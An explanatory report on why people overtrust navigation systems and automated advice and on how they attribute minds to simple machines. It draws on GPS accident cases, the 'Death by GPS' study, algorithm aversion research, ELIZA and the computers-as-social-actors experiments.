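# Seeing minds in simple machines and overtrusting the advice of navigation systems and personality tests

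## What overtrust is and how it is measured

Overtrust in a machine means relying on its advice more than the accuracy of that advice justifies in the situation. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits, where pilots work beside automatic systems that are nearly always right, and later in hospitals, cars and robotics. Another body of research deals with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, such as beliefs, intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize even very simple machines, and they may follow a machine's advice because they take it for something that knows. However, people can also follow a machine blindly without attributing a mind to it, or chat with it at length and ignore its advice. Evidence that people overtrust machines is therefore not enough to show that seeing a mind in the machine is the cause.

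On January 20, 2026, a truck driver in Arizona drove a tractor-trailer onto Fish Creek Bridge, a small bridge built in 1923, and got stuck. According to the state police statement in CDLLife's *Truck driver ignored signs and followed GPS before getting stuck* (2026), he admitted seeing several warning signs, including a ban on trailers, a 40-foot limit for trucks and a notice that only four-wheel-drive vehicles should proceed. The police reported that he continued "because his GPS said to go that way." (GPS is strictly the satellite positioning a navigation system uses, but most people call the whole device a GPS.) A driver explaining himself to the police has some reason to blame the device. People also commonly use "said" when talking about directions, so the remark doesn't show that he thought the device knew anything.

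In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people sham astrology and personality assessments and a simulated investment game, then showed them predictions about how they would behave as investors. The researchers had made up the predictions and labelled them as the work of AI, astrology or personality psychology. In their statistical model, the baseline participant with a favourable prediction rated its validity at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to AI, about 0.7 points lower when it was attributed to astrology, and about the same when it was attributed to personality psychology. An unfavourable prediction lowered the rating by roughly 1.2 points, whatever the label.

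The driver and the test-taker made different mistakes. The driver had good evidence about this particular bridge but followed an adviser that is usually right instead. The test-taker had no evidence about the adviser's accuracy and mistook a pleasing fit for proof. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) explains that when a description suits nearly everybody, one person's agreement with it cannot show that the test picked up anything about that person. Unlike the driver, the test-taker has not yet acted on the advice, having believed a report about their investing without moving their savings because of it.

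### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that an adviser will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by asking people, for instance to rate their confidence in a system from 1 to 5. Reliance is acting on the advice, which researchers measure by watching what people do. Lee and colleagues measured only belief. The Arizona police saw what someone did and afterwards heard an explanation for it.

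In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) treat a person's decision to use a system as only a proxy for trust, because habit or inattention can produce the same behaviour. Their example is a driver who has got used to a red warning light and no longer thinks about whether the car is safe. Similarly, the trucker may have kept going partly because he saw nowhere to turn a long trailer round.

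People's reported trust and their behavior sometimes change together. Ullrich and colleagues had 110 people imagine leaving a cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, participants chose between an excursion and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding. As the robot kept working, trust ratings rose quickly and participants checked less often. In the fourth week, the robot failed three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant had gone on the excursions.

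The trust people report can differ from how they act. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet money on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had watched the model at work rated their confidence in the two about equally, but most of them bet on the human, a preference that a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

That is why this report defines overtrust in terms of reliance. Many researchers define it as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, calibrated trust as trust that matches them, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. These definitions are reasonable, but nobody knows what accuracy a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to. Researchers can, however, compare what people do with the accuracy of the advice they act on.

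Automation bias, a narrower term, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person carries out a wrong instruction, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a writer misses a typo that the spell-checker did not underline. If the trucker's account is right, he made an error of commission.

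### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In most laboratory work on reliance, a participant answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again. Psychologists call this procedure the judge-advisor system. Comparing the participant's first and second answers measures the advisor's influence without relying on participants to describe their own feelings.

When the answer is a choice between options, the natural measure is the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which a person drops their own answer for the adviser's. Cases of agreement are excluded because there is no different answer to switch to. Someone who disagrees with the adviser on 30 questions and switches to the adviser's answer on 18 of them has a switch rate of 60%.

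When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice, so researchers compute the "weight on advice" instead. This is how far a person moved their answer, divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Suppose somebody guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163, and settles on 153. The weight on advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

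Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure but varied the label on the advice. All participants in a given task saw the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Because the advice was identical, any difference in the weight they gave it had to come from the label. This method cannot by itself show that anyone relied too much on the advice, since that depends on how good the advice was and how good the person would have been without it.

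### What a disagreement is worth

For a choice between two options, a little algebra supplies the missing benchmark. Let *a* be the adviser's accuracy, *h* the person's own accuracy, and *d* the share of questions on which they disagree. With only two options, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Write *x* for the share of all questions on which only the adviser is right, and *y* for the share on which only the person is right. Together these make up all the disagreements:

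x + y = d

The adviser's accuracy is *x* plus the share of questions that both get right. The person's accuracy is *y* plus that same share. Subtracting one from the other removes the part they have in common:

x − y = a − h

Adding the two equations and halving gives x = (d + a − h)/2. The chance that the adviser is right, given a disagreement, is *x* as a fraction of *d*:

**x/d = 1/2 + (a − h)/(2d)**

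If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and they disagree on 30% of questions, the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree is 1/2 + 0.2/0.6, or about 0.83. In a hundred questions, both are right on 65, both are wrong on 5, and they disagree on 30. The adviser is right on 25 of those 30, and the person is right on the other 5.

If the adviser is even slightly more accurate than the person, the adviser is more likely than not to be right when they disagree, and a person with nothing else to go on should switch every time. In the example, switching on a random half of the disagreements raises the person's accuracy from 70% to 80%, and switching on all of them raises it to 90%. A switch rate of 100% is therefore the best available policy here, although it looks servile. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time and the rate of disagreement is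 the same, the formula gives a one-third chance that the adviser is right in a disagreement, and each switch makes the person worse off on average. The same switch rate can be sound judgement or overtrust, depending on *a* and *h*.

The rate of disagreement, *d*, also matters. If the adviser is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, *d* can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.2, the adviser is right in every disagreement, because the person is also wrong whenever the adviser is. At 0.4, the adviser is right in 75% of disagreements. With three or more options, the two can give different wrong answers, which lowers the adviser's chance of being right in a disagreement by half the share of disagreements in which this happens.

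### Why a good average can fail at one turn

The 83% is an average over all disagreements, and it applies to a person who cannot tell one disagreement from another. A driver who has just read a warning sign can distinguish this disagreement from the others, because the sign is evidence about this particular road.

In the worked example, when the person and the adviser disagree, the odds are 25 to 5, or 5 to 1, that the adviser is right. If, among disagreements, a "road closed" sign is a hundred times as likely to appear where the adviser is wrong as where the adviser is right, seeing one changes the odds to 5 to 100, and the chance that the adviser is right falls below 5%. The figure of a hundred is invented, but highway departments do put up such signs to mark closed roads. Following a generally accurate adviser can therefore be a sensible policy overall and still be a mistake at a particular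 turn. A person who always switches to the adviser's answer gets 90 out of 100 questions right. A person who used signs to identify the five questions where only the adviser is wrong, and didn't switch on those, would get 95.

Whether someone overtrusted a device depends on the evidence they had at the time. In 2015 a driver who may have been following GPS directions went off a demolished bridge in Indiana, and his wife died. In NBC Chicago's *Woman Dies in Fiery Crash After Husband Drives Car Off Bridge*, a sheriff's spokeswoman describes "Road Closed" signs and concrete barricades across the road. But a state official later disclosed that at least one barrier and one sign were out of place before the couple arrived, according to Equipment World's *One dead after couple drives off demolished bridge in Indiana*. The case for overtrust is weaker if the driver had fewer warnings.

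The formula also gives every error the same weight, although some errors on the road do more harm than others. Turning back needlessly wastes some time. Even if the navigation system had a 95% chance of being right, turning back would be the better choice if wrongly going on would do more than 19 times as much harm as turning back needlessly. Ullrich and colleagues report a definition of overtrust in robots that accounts for this difference, in which a person misunderstands the risk by underestimating the chance of a mistake, the loss it would cause, or both.

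### Underuse of good advice

The opposite error is to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues named one form of this error algorithm aversion. In their introductory example, they suggest that a commuter who misjudges traffic and arrives late will think little of the mistake, but will lose confidence in a GPS device that makes the same one.

They tested the idea in five studies. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real business students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, some saw a statistical model's results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. In the later studies, they varied the payment, switched the forecasts from students to airline passenger numbers for US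 states, and had people choose between the model and another person.

Human forecasters produced 15–29% more error than the model on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. Yet seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. Across the studies, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, but they were still among the people least likely to bet on it. Seeing humans make larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

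Unrealistic expectations may be part of the trouble, because an ordinary error can shock people who expect far too much of the machine. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

Logg and colleagues found an effect that looks like the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. When people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they gave identical advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. The gap also appeared in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's to another participant's, and 66% preferred an algorithm's to their own. The 119 researchers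 who tried to predict the attraction result expected, on average, that people would give the algorithm's advice less weight.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst's studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent, and aversion appeared after people saw it make errors.

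Appreciation is also different from overtrust. It is a preference for an algorithm over a human adviser, and people can have it while using both too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 people. By the researchers' reckoning, participants should have given this advice a weight of 1, but they gave it 0.34. They should have given advice from a single random person a weight of 0.5, but gave it 0.24. Seventy national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the lay sample did, also discounted advice from every source, and were less accurate than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm.

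*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Even so, the trucker is not unusual. Anyone who watches a forecasting model sees it fail within minutes, because it misses by some margin on most questions, whereas a navigation system can go for months without a visible failure. In the pet-feeder experiment, a long run of success led people to stop checking.

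## How people come to treat simple machines as if they had minds

People need no long record of success to see a mind in something. A few moving shapes can be enough.

### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes, made by photographing cardboard cut-outs frame by frame. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. The two triangles bump into each other repeatedly while the disc moves into the rectangle, and the large triangle then goes in after it. Later the small triangle and the disc leave the screen together, and the large triangle strikes the walls of the rectangle until they break.

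The first group, 34 women, watched the film twice with no instruction except to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, nearly always people (two chose birds), and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, she escapes with one of them, and the other smashes up his room in a rage. The exception used geometric terms almost throughout, but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

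A second group of 36 was told to interpret the shapes as persons and then answered ten questions, such as what kind of person the big triangle was. Thirty-five of them described it as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Because this group was told to see persons, only the first group's responses can show how readily people do so without a prompt. A third group of 44, also told to see persons, watched the film backwards. All but two saw persons, though their stories varied widely. One woman saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another saw a couple arguing over a child.

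Heider and Simmel traced these readings to judgements about what caused each movement. Viewers first decided which shape had caused a movement, then gave that shape a motive. If one shape runs into another and the second then moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow, and when the film runs backwards they see the shape that was hit as the attacker. The door moved only when a shape was touching it, while the shapes moved on their own, so viewers always took the shapes to be moving the door. When one shape travels behind another, viewers may see it as chasing or following, depending on what they already believe about the pair.

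None of this shows that the women believed a piece of cardboard wanted anything. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote of fighting and chasing when they listed the scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. The women may have talked of a bully and his victims for the same reason, as a compact way to record what moved where.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that, unlike the shapes, could reply to people in a limited way. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer at MIT, and the program typed a response. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who largely reflects a patient's statements back to the patient.

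In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "You are afraid of me", and the program replies "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you" without using the meaning of "afraid". It checks each word of the user's sentence, from left to right, against a list of keywords, replacing "you" with "I" and "me" with "you" as it goes. This leaves "I are afraid of you". Since "you" is a keyword, the program tries the templates stored under it in order. The first requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second requires "I are" with anything before or after, so it fits. The program then takes the words after "I are" and attaches them to a stock opening, rotating through the several that belong to the template. It had already used "What makes you think I am" on an earlier remark, so it uses the next one, "Does it please you to believe I am".

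The program's cleverest-looking reply in the conversation comes when it finds no keyword in the user's message. The user has been talking about a father who is afraid of everybody, and then types only "Bullies". For such cases, the program stores a few replies made from the user's earlier sentences containing "my". It prints one of these, a question about whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend making the user come there. A reader naturally sees a therapist linking the father, the bullies and the boyfriend.

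Weizenbaum understood that ELIZA seemed to have a mind mostly because of what users assumed about it. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA and credited it with background knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum reported that some of them were very hard to convince that it was not human.

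Ten years later Weizenbaum gave more examples, which *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025) quotes at length. His secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He called this "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

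The stories do not fully support that diagnosis. People also want privacy when they write a diary, and would object to someone collecting the pages, without supposing that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum did not count how many users reacted in these ways, or ask them systematically what they believed. Still, the name "ELIZA effect" has stuck. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use it to mean reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. They also cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who argue that the impression quickly disappears when one actually uses ELIZA.

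The stories are also limited as evidence of overtrust, because ELIZA asked questions and gave hardly any advice. Its users showed that people will confide in a simple program, but not that they will follow its suggestions.

### Are people polite to computers?

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford, whose research programme is called "computers are social actors", thought that people treat computers socially without believing that they have minds or feelings. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on 35 studies to argue that everyone, including experts, automatically applies the rules of ordinary social life to computers and television, and will deny it if asked. Researchers therefore cannot settle the matter by asking people whether computers have feelings, and have to observe whether people follow social rules when they use them.

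Politeness is a convenient social rule to test on computers. Students are kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks them in person how it went than when a stranger asks. Nass, Moon and Carney gave a full description in 1999 of an experiment that replaced the teacher with a computer. Each student sat at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. Students believed that the computer was choosing facts to suit what they already knew, but everyone saw the same 20. They then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The computer told every student that they had got eight right, and after each question it praised its own performance as a tutor. Finally, the students rated how well adjectives such as "helpful", "friendly" and "competent" described the sessions.

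Ten students recorded their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The researchers had left out obvious human touches, so the program had no face or voice and never called itself "I" or used the student's name.

Students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who moved to a different computer. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a further sign of tact. Students who answered on paper, like those who switched computers, gave less favorable ratings.

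Reeves and Nass argued that people spare a computer's feelings because the human brain evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person. Weggemans sets out the psychological version of this explanation, which borrows Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness. A few cues, such as language, turn-taking or a role like "tutor", set off a familiar social routine, and people carry it through without processing the other cues that make it inappropriate. On this account, the students were following a habit, much as somebody might say "sorry" after bumping into a door, and had no belief about the computer's feelings. Nass and Moon therefore rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of the findings.

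Another of the group's experiments is more relevant to advice. According to Weggemans, some people watched news on a television labelled for news, and others watched the same clips on one labelled for both news and entertainment. Those who watched the "specialist" set thought the news itself was better. They are unlikely to have thought the television knew more about current affairs. If a label can give a machine authority, people may defer to an adviser without seeing a mind in it.

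### The replication

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with the original scripts and 132 participants at a Dutch university, but dropped the paper condition. Seventy-four people rated the tutor on the computer they had just used, and 58 rated it on an identical one next door. Both groups gave it an average of 5.7, and the spread of their answers did not differ reliably.

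Her sample was large enough to detect an effect the size of the original one, which was about one and a half standard deviations. By a rough calculation from her figures, a politeness effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation would be hard to reconcile with her result. She could still have missed a small effect.

Heyselaar infers that the effect depends on the technology being new. The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers daily, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was new to them. Her own participants had grown up with such technology. If she is right, Reeves and Nass were wrong about a central claim of their theory, that neither experience nor expertise makes the response go away.

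Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but Heyselaar did not vary or measure it. The effect may also never have been as large as it looked, since groups of ten can differ greatly by chance. To support her explanation, Heyselaar sorts earlier studies into those with novel machines, which found social responses, and those with familiar machines, which didn't. The sorting is loose, since she counts a lost robot that asked for help in 2016 as novel but robots in a 2021 study as familiar. She also raises a problem with her own comparison. People now expect computers to share data over the internet, so participants who moved next door may have assumed that the first computer would receive their ratings, and been polite in both rooms.

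Other experiments had already cast doubt on the idea that people treat computers just as they treat other people. Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them that they were talking to a person in the next room. Participants behaved differently depending on whether they believed they were talking to a person or a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) likewise found that people made more effort to appease or engage an interviewer they thought was human. More recently, *One size fits all?* reports that, in a test of everyday considerateness adapted for robots, participants treated the robots less considerately than people treat one another.

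These results are compatible with some social response to machines, but they count against the strong claim that people respond to media just as they respond to real life. They also make it risky to assume that people obey a navigation system because they automatically treat computers as people.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

Nass's account does little to explain why one person sees a mind in a machine and another does not. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo addressed that question in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They treated anthropomorphism as an ordinary inference from the familiar to the unfamiliar, and proposed three factors that make it more or less likely.

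People treat simple machines as if they had minds partly because they learn what it is like to be a person earlier, and in more detail, than they learn anything about machines. They therefore start by assuming that a machine works like a person, and correct that assumption if they have a better model. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes treating an opaque system like a person as a coping strategy that often works well. A navigation system reminds drivers of a passenger with a map because it gives directions in words. But a driver who knows that the device searches a stored network of roads for the quickest path can explain why it chose a narrow lane by saying that the map probably lists the lane as an ordinary road.

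People also see minds in machines because they need to predict and explain what happens around them, a need called effectance motivation. They look for a mind when something matters to them and they cannot tell what it will do next. While a navigation system follows the motorway the driver would have chosen anyway, the driver has no need to explain how it works. When it suddenly directs the driver off at an unfamiliar exit, the driver may reason that it must know about a traffic jam. So drivers are most likely to credit the device with knowledge when they disagree with it, which is also when their reliance on it shows.

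The last factor is the need for company. People who lack human contact should be more likely to treat a machine as a companion. A trucker alone in the cab at night might grow fond of his navigation system's voice, or talk back to it. It is less clear why fondness would make him follow its directions onto a bridge, since people often ignore the advice of companions they like.

Some of what Sherry Turkle observed in her studies of computer users, which Weggemans summarizes, fits the theory. Young children credited computers with feelings and intentions because the machines were interactive and unpredictable, and they did so less as they grew older and learned how computers differ from people. The loss of politeness that Heyselaar reports would fit too, if thirty years with computers have given people a better model of them. On the other side, Freire and colleagues report that people attribute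 consciousness to today's chatbots more, not less, the more they use them. (People who see a mind in a chatbot may of course use it more for that reason.)

The theory also makes it harder to explain overtrust by anthropomorphism. It implies that people should be more likely to see minds in unpredictable machines than in reliable ones, but people stopped checking on the feeding robot because it was reliable. Turkle's example of an airline ticket agent illustrates how someone can see a machine as acting on its own and still think poorly of its judgement. When a flight was overbooked, the agent told angry passengers that the computer had fouled up, and Turkle concluded that she really did experience it as something that acted on its own and deserved the blame.

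### Knowing and feeling

Attributing a mind to something can mean believing that it can think or believing that it can feel. In a 2007 survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on capacities such as planning, remembering, feeling pain and feeling hunger. The answers fell along two dimensions, which psychologists usually call agency (capacities like planning and self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure and consciousness). People gave the robot a fair amount of agency and very little experience. Because "agency" has several other meanings, "attribution of intelligence" is a clearer name here for the belief that a machine can know, remember, reason or plan.

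A driver who believes a navigation system is intelligent and knows the state of the roads has a reason to follow its advice. Whether that reason is good depends on what the device has stored. Believing that the device has experience, meaning the capacity to feel, gives no such reason, because feelings would not make its directions more accurate. That belief might still affect behaviour, for instance if a driver did not want to hurt the device's feelings by ignoring it, or took its apparent concern as a sign of good faith.

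The distinction also shows that some of the classic findings have little in common. The politeness experiment concerns consideration for a computer's feelings, or a habit that resembles it. Weizenbaum's users seem to have credited ELIZA with both understanding and sympathy. Heider and Simmel's students gave the triangles motives and emotions, but the experiment did not test whether they would trust a triangle's advice. A single questionnaire score for "anthropomorphism" that combines knowing and feeling can therefore hide how much people think a machine knows, which is the part that matters for reliance.

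### When it helps to treat a machine as a believer

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued that attributing mental states to machines is not always an error. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that even a thermostat can have beliefs, though only three: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the statement carries the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He granted that nobody needs such language for a thermostat, whose mechanism is easy to grasp, but he used the example because a simple case makes it clear what ascribing a belief means.

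If somebody puts a hot lamp beneath a thermostat on a winter evening, the thermostat will shut off the heating even though the room is cold. People can predict this without knowing anything about the wiring if they think of the thermostat as wanting the room to be comfortable and believing that it is too hot.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this kind of reasoning into a general strategy called the intentional stance. To predict what a system will do, one assumes it has certain goals and information, then works out what it would be rational for it to do. One could instead predict its behaviour from its physics or its design. Freire and colleagues use Dennett's example of a chess program, where it is far more practical to say that the program "wants" to protect its queen than to trace the computer's operations. They read the stance as a practical device that implies nothing about the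 machine's real nature. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

However that dispute is settled, the predictions come out right only when people attribute to the machine the goals and information it really works with. The thermostat example fails when somebody expects the device to notice the shivering, because it registers only the temperature at one spot on the wall. A person in the room would notice, and the mistake comes from adding a person's beliefs to the thermostat's three.

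ELIZA can lead people into the same mistake on a larger scale. Weizenbaum imagined a user who says he is not married and later speaks of his wife. A human listener would wonder whether he was widowed, divorced or confused, but ELIZA could not, because it kept only a few of the user's sentences. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not just to keep a conversation going. Someone who knew ELIZA's templates could predict its next reply almost word for word, while someone who treated it as a listener would find the reply plausible but badly misjudge what ELIZA could do with the user's answer.

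The intentional stance works well for navigation systems most of the time. A driver who supposes that the device "wants" to reach the destination quickly will correctly expect a new route after a missed turn. The stance misleads drivers when they also suppose that the device knows what a local guide would know. A guide in the passenger seat who sees a "road closed" sign and still says to carry on may have a reason, such as having driven through that morning, whereas a device may say to carry on only because it has no record of the closure.

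Seeing a mind in a navigation device could produce overtrust by leading a driver to assume that the device has already taken a warning sign into account. The driver would then trust the device no less on seeing the sign, and would keep following it because it has usually been right. However, a driver who sees no mind in the device can make the same mistake by assuming that the company behind the map would have removed a closed road.

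## Accidents in which people followed navigation systems

A map company may well want to keep closed and dangerous roads out of its directions, but a navigation system can account only for what is in its database. For many minor roads, that is little more than their routes.

### How the software chooses a road

A navigation system stores the road network as junctions joined by links. Each link has a weight, usually its estimated travel time in minutes, calculated from its length and a likely speed. The software adds up the weights of the links along each route and picks the route with the lowest total.

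Suppose a driver can get from town A to town B either by the highway through C or by a short paved road to D and then a dirt track across the hills. The database contains the track's route but not its surface, so the software uses its default speed for minor country roads, 60 km/h.

| Link | Length | Assumed speed | Assumed time | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C, highway | 60 km | 100 km/h | 36 min | 36 min |
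| C to B, highway | 40 km | 80 km/h | 30 min | 30 min |
| A to D, paved road | 10 km | 60 km/h | 10 min | 10 min |
| D to B, dirt track | 40 km | 60 km/h | 40 min | 120 min |

The standard method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the start and always continues from the nearest junction it has not yet dealt with. D is 10 minutes from A, and C is 36. The software therefore continues from D first and calculates a time to B of 10 + 40 = 50 minutes. It then continues from C, which gives 36 + 30 = 66 minutes. Since 50 is less than 66, the software directs the driver over the dirt track. That route actually takes 130 minutes in dry weather, and the car may not get through after heavy rain.

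The assumed speed does not have to be wildly optimistic for this to happen, since the method chooses the track at any assumed speed above about 43 km/h. Commercial systems use faster versions of the method and add penalties for turns, tolls and traffic jams, but they still choose the route with the lowest total according to their data.

Software that searches for the fastest route also tends to choose roads that its database wrongly lists as fast. It avoids roads wrongly listed as slow, so hardly anybody notices those errors. An unexpected shortcut is therefore more likely than an ordinary stretch of road to rest on bad data. A surprising turn onto a dirt track is a reason to suspect that information is missing, but the driver may think that the device must know something.

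Better data would not help a driver who has chosen the "shortest" route in the settings, because the system then compares routes only by length. It would choose the 50 km track over the 100 km alternative even if the database described every pothole.

### A collection of 158 accidents

*Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of accidents involving navigation systems. The researchers contacted police departments and transport safety agencies and found that nobody kept a record of such accidents. So they used newspaper reports, as public health researchers had done for other rare events, such as collisions between wheelchairs and motor vehicles.

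The researchers searched the news database LexisNexis for English-language stories published in 2010 or later, refining their keywords as they went. They found 408 relevant articles, about 41% of what the search returned. Two researchers read every article, discarded opinion columns that described no particular accident, and kept the more detailed story when two covered the same accident. This left 158 stories, each about a different accident.

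Two coders, each with master's degrees in geography and computer science, classified the accidents by type, seriousness, weather, road surface and technical cause. They also noted whether the article mentioned distraction and whether the driver was local. To check that they applied the categories consistently, both coded the same 40 articles. Their agreement on technical causes was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

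The accidents killed 52 people, including two children. Of the accidents, 44 or 45 were fatal (the paper gives both figures), and another 23 caused serious injuries. In the rest, people lost money or time, or got into trouble with the law. One group of skiers set out for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away in southern France.

Crashes made up 57% of the accidents, and in another 20% the car got stranded or stuck. Long detours accounted for 16%, and the rest involved driving on the wrong side of the road or trespassing. Of the crashes, 57% involved only one vehicle, compared with 15% in a national sample of crashes reported to US police. Collisions with overhead bridges, buildings, walls and guardrails accounted for 42% of the crashes in the collection and less than 2% of those in the national sample.

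The coders assigned a technical cause to about 120 of the accidents. In 64 of these (53%), the database had missing or incorrect information about a road. The most common problems involved the road's physical condition, such as its surface or width (30 accidents), and the clearance under a bridge (17), which mattered mainly to trucks. Missing or misplaced roads played a part in only five accidents, and satellite positioning errors in none. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies have been adding roads faster than they add the information drivers need to use them safely.

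Drivers in these accidents went wrong for quite different reasons. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option and followed a little-maintained road into rural Nevada. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The software had given them the type of route they selected, but they apparently had no idea what kind of road that setting could lead to.

A British family spent four days stuck in the Australian outback on an unpaved road that torrential rain had turned to mud. They had followed their navigation device's directions because they thought it was offering a major shortcut. This is perhaps the study's clearest case of people crediting a device with useful knowledge, though the family may have meant only that the route looked quicker.

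Another driver was approaching a freeway at night, where the on-ramp ran beside a railway line. The instruction was to turn right, and he turned onto the railway. Ten kilometres later, a train destroyed his car after he had jumped out. The route was correct, but the instruction did not distinguish between two right turns a few metres apart.

### How many of the drivers overtrusted the device?

The study's published counts do not show how many drivers overtrusted their navigation systems, because its categories describe what went wrong with the technology. A truck that hits a low bridge counts as a case of missing clearance data, whether the driver ignored a large sign showing the height, which is overtrust, or came round a bend and had no time to read one, which is not.

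Many of the drivers were distracted when they crashed, rather than following advice. The articles mentioned distraction in 21 of the fatal accidents, nearly half, and distraction was significantly associated with more serious outcomes. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming the map, and another injured a cyclist while using the device to look for a place to eat. Other distractions, such as changing the radio station, might have led to the same accidents.

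The articles gave enough information to classify drivers as local or non-local in only about a hundred of the 158 accidents, and 78% of those involved non-local drivers. Lin and colleagues point out that people probably use navigation systems more in places they do not know, so we would expect some excess of visitors even if they were no more gullible than locals. Visitors also have less local knowledge to check the directions against. A woman who drove into a swamp explained that she did not know the area at all, "so I just thought it was okay". A driver who knows so little about an area is right to follow a generally accurate system at most turns, so whether this woman overtrusted hers depends on how much of the swamp she could see.

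The collection also can't be used to measure risk, because nobody knows how many trips ended safely. Fifty-two deaths over several years would be far more alarming if navigation systems had a few thousand users than if they had hundreds of millions. The systems have probably also saved lives by guiding people to hospitals or keeping them from getting lost.

The proportions depend partly on which accidents make the news. Editors tend to prefer fatal accidents, and presumably strange ones, which may partly explain the high share of cars wedged under bridges. When a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to report that the navigation system was involved, so the collection may miss such deaths. A driver who survives can blame the device whether or not it was at fault. Since 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries, the pattern may differ elsewhere.

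The study shows that these accidents happen, that they can be fatal, and that gaps in the data often contribute to them, but not how often drivers continued despite good evidence that the directions were wrong.

### Cars on the railway in Seattle

Such accidents have continued, although maps have improved a great deal since 2010. On the evening of June 2, 2026, a 70-year-old driver drove onto Seattle's light-rail tracks at a street crossing and continued along them to Mount Baker station, where the line is elevated. Carscoops reported that police said she had been following her GPS. She was unhurt. According to Seattle Transit Blog's *Driver blocks trains on elevated tracks at Mount Baker station* (2026), buses replaced trains on part of the line while crews removed the car.

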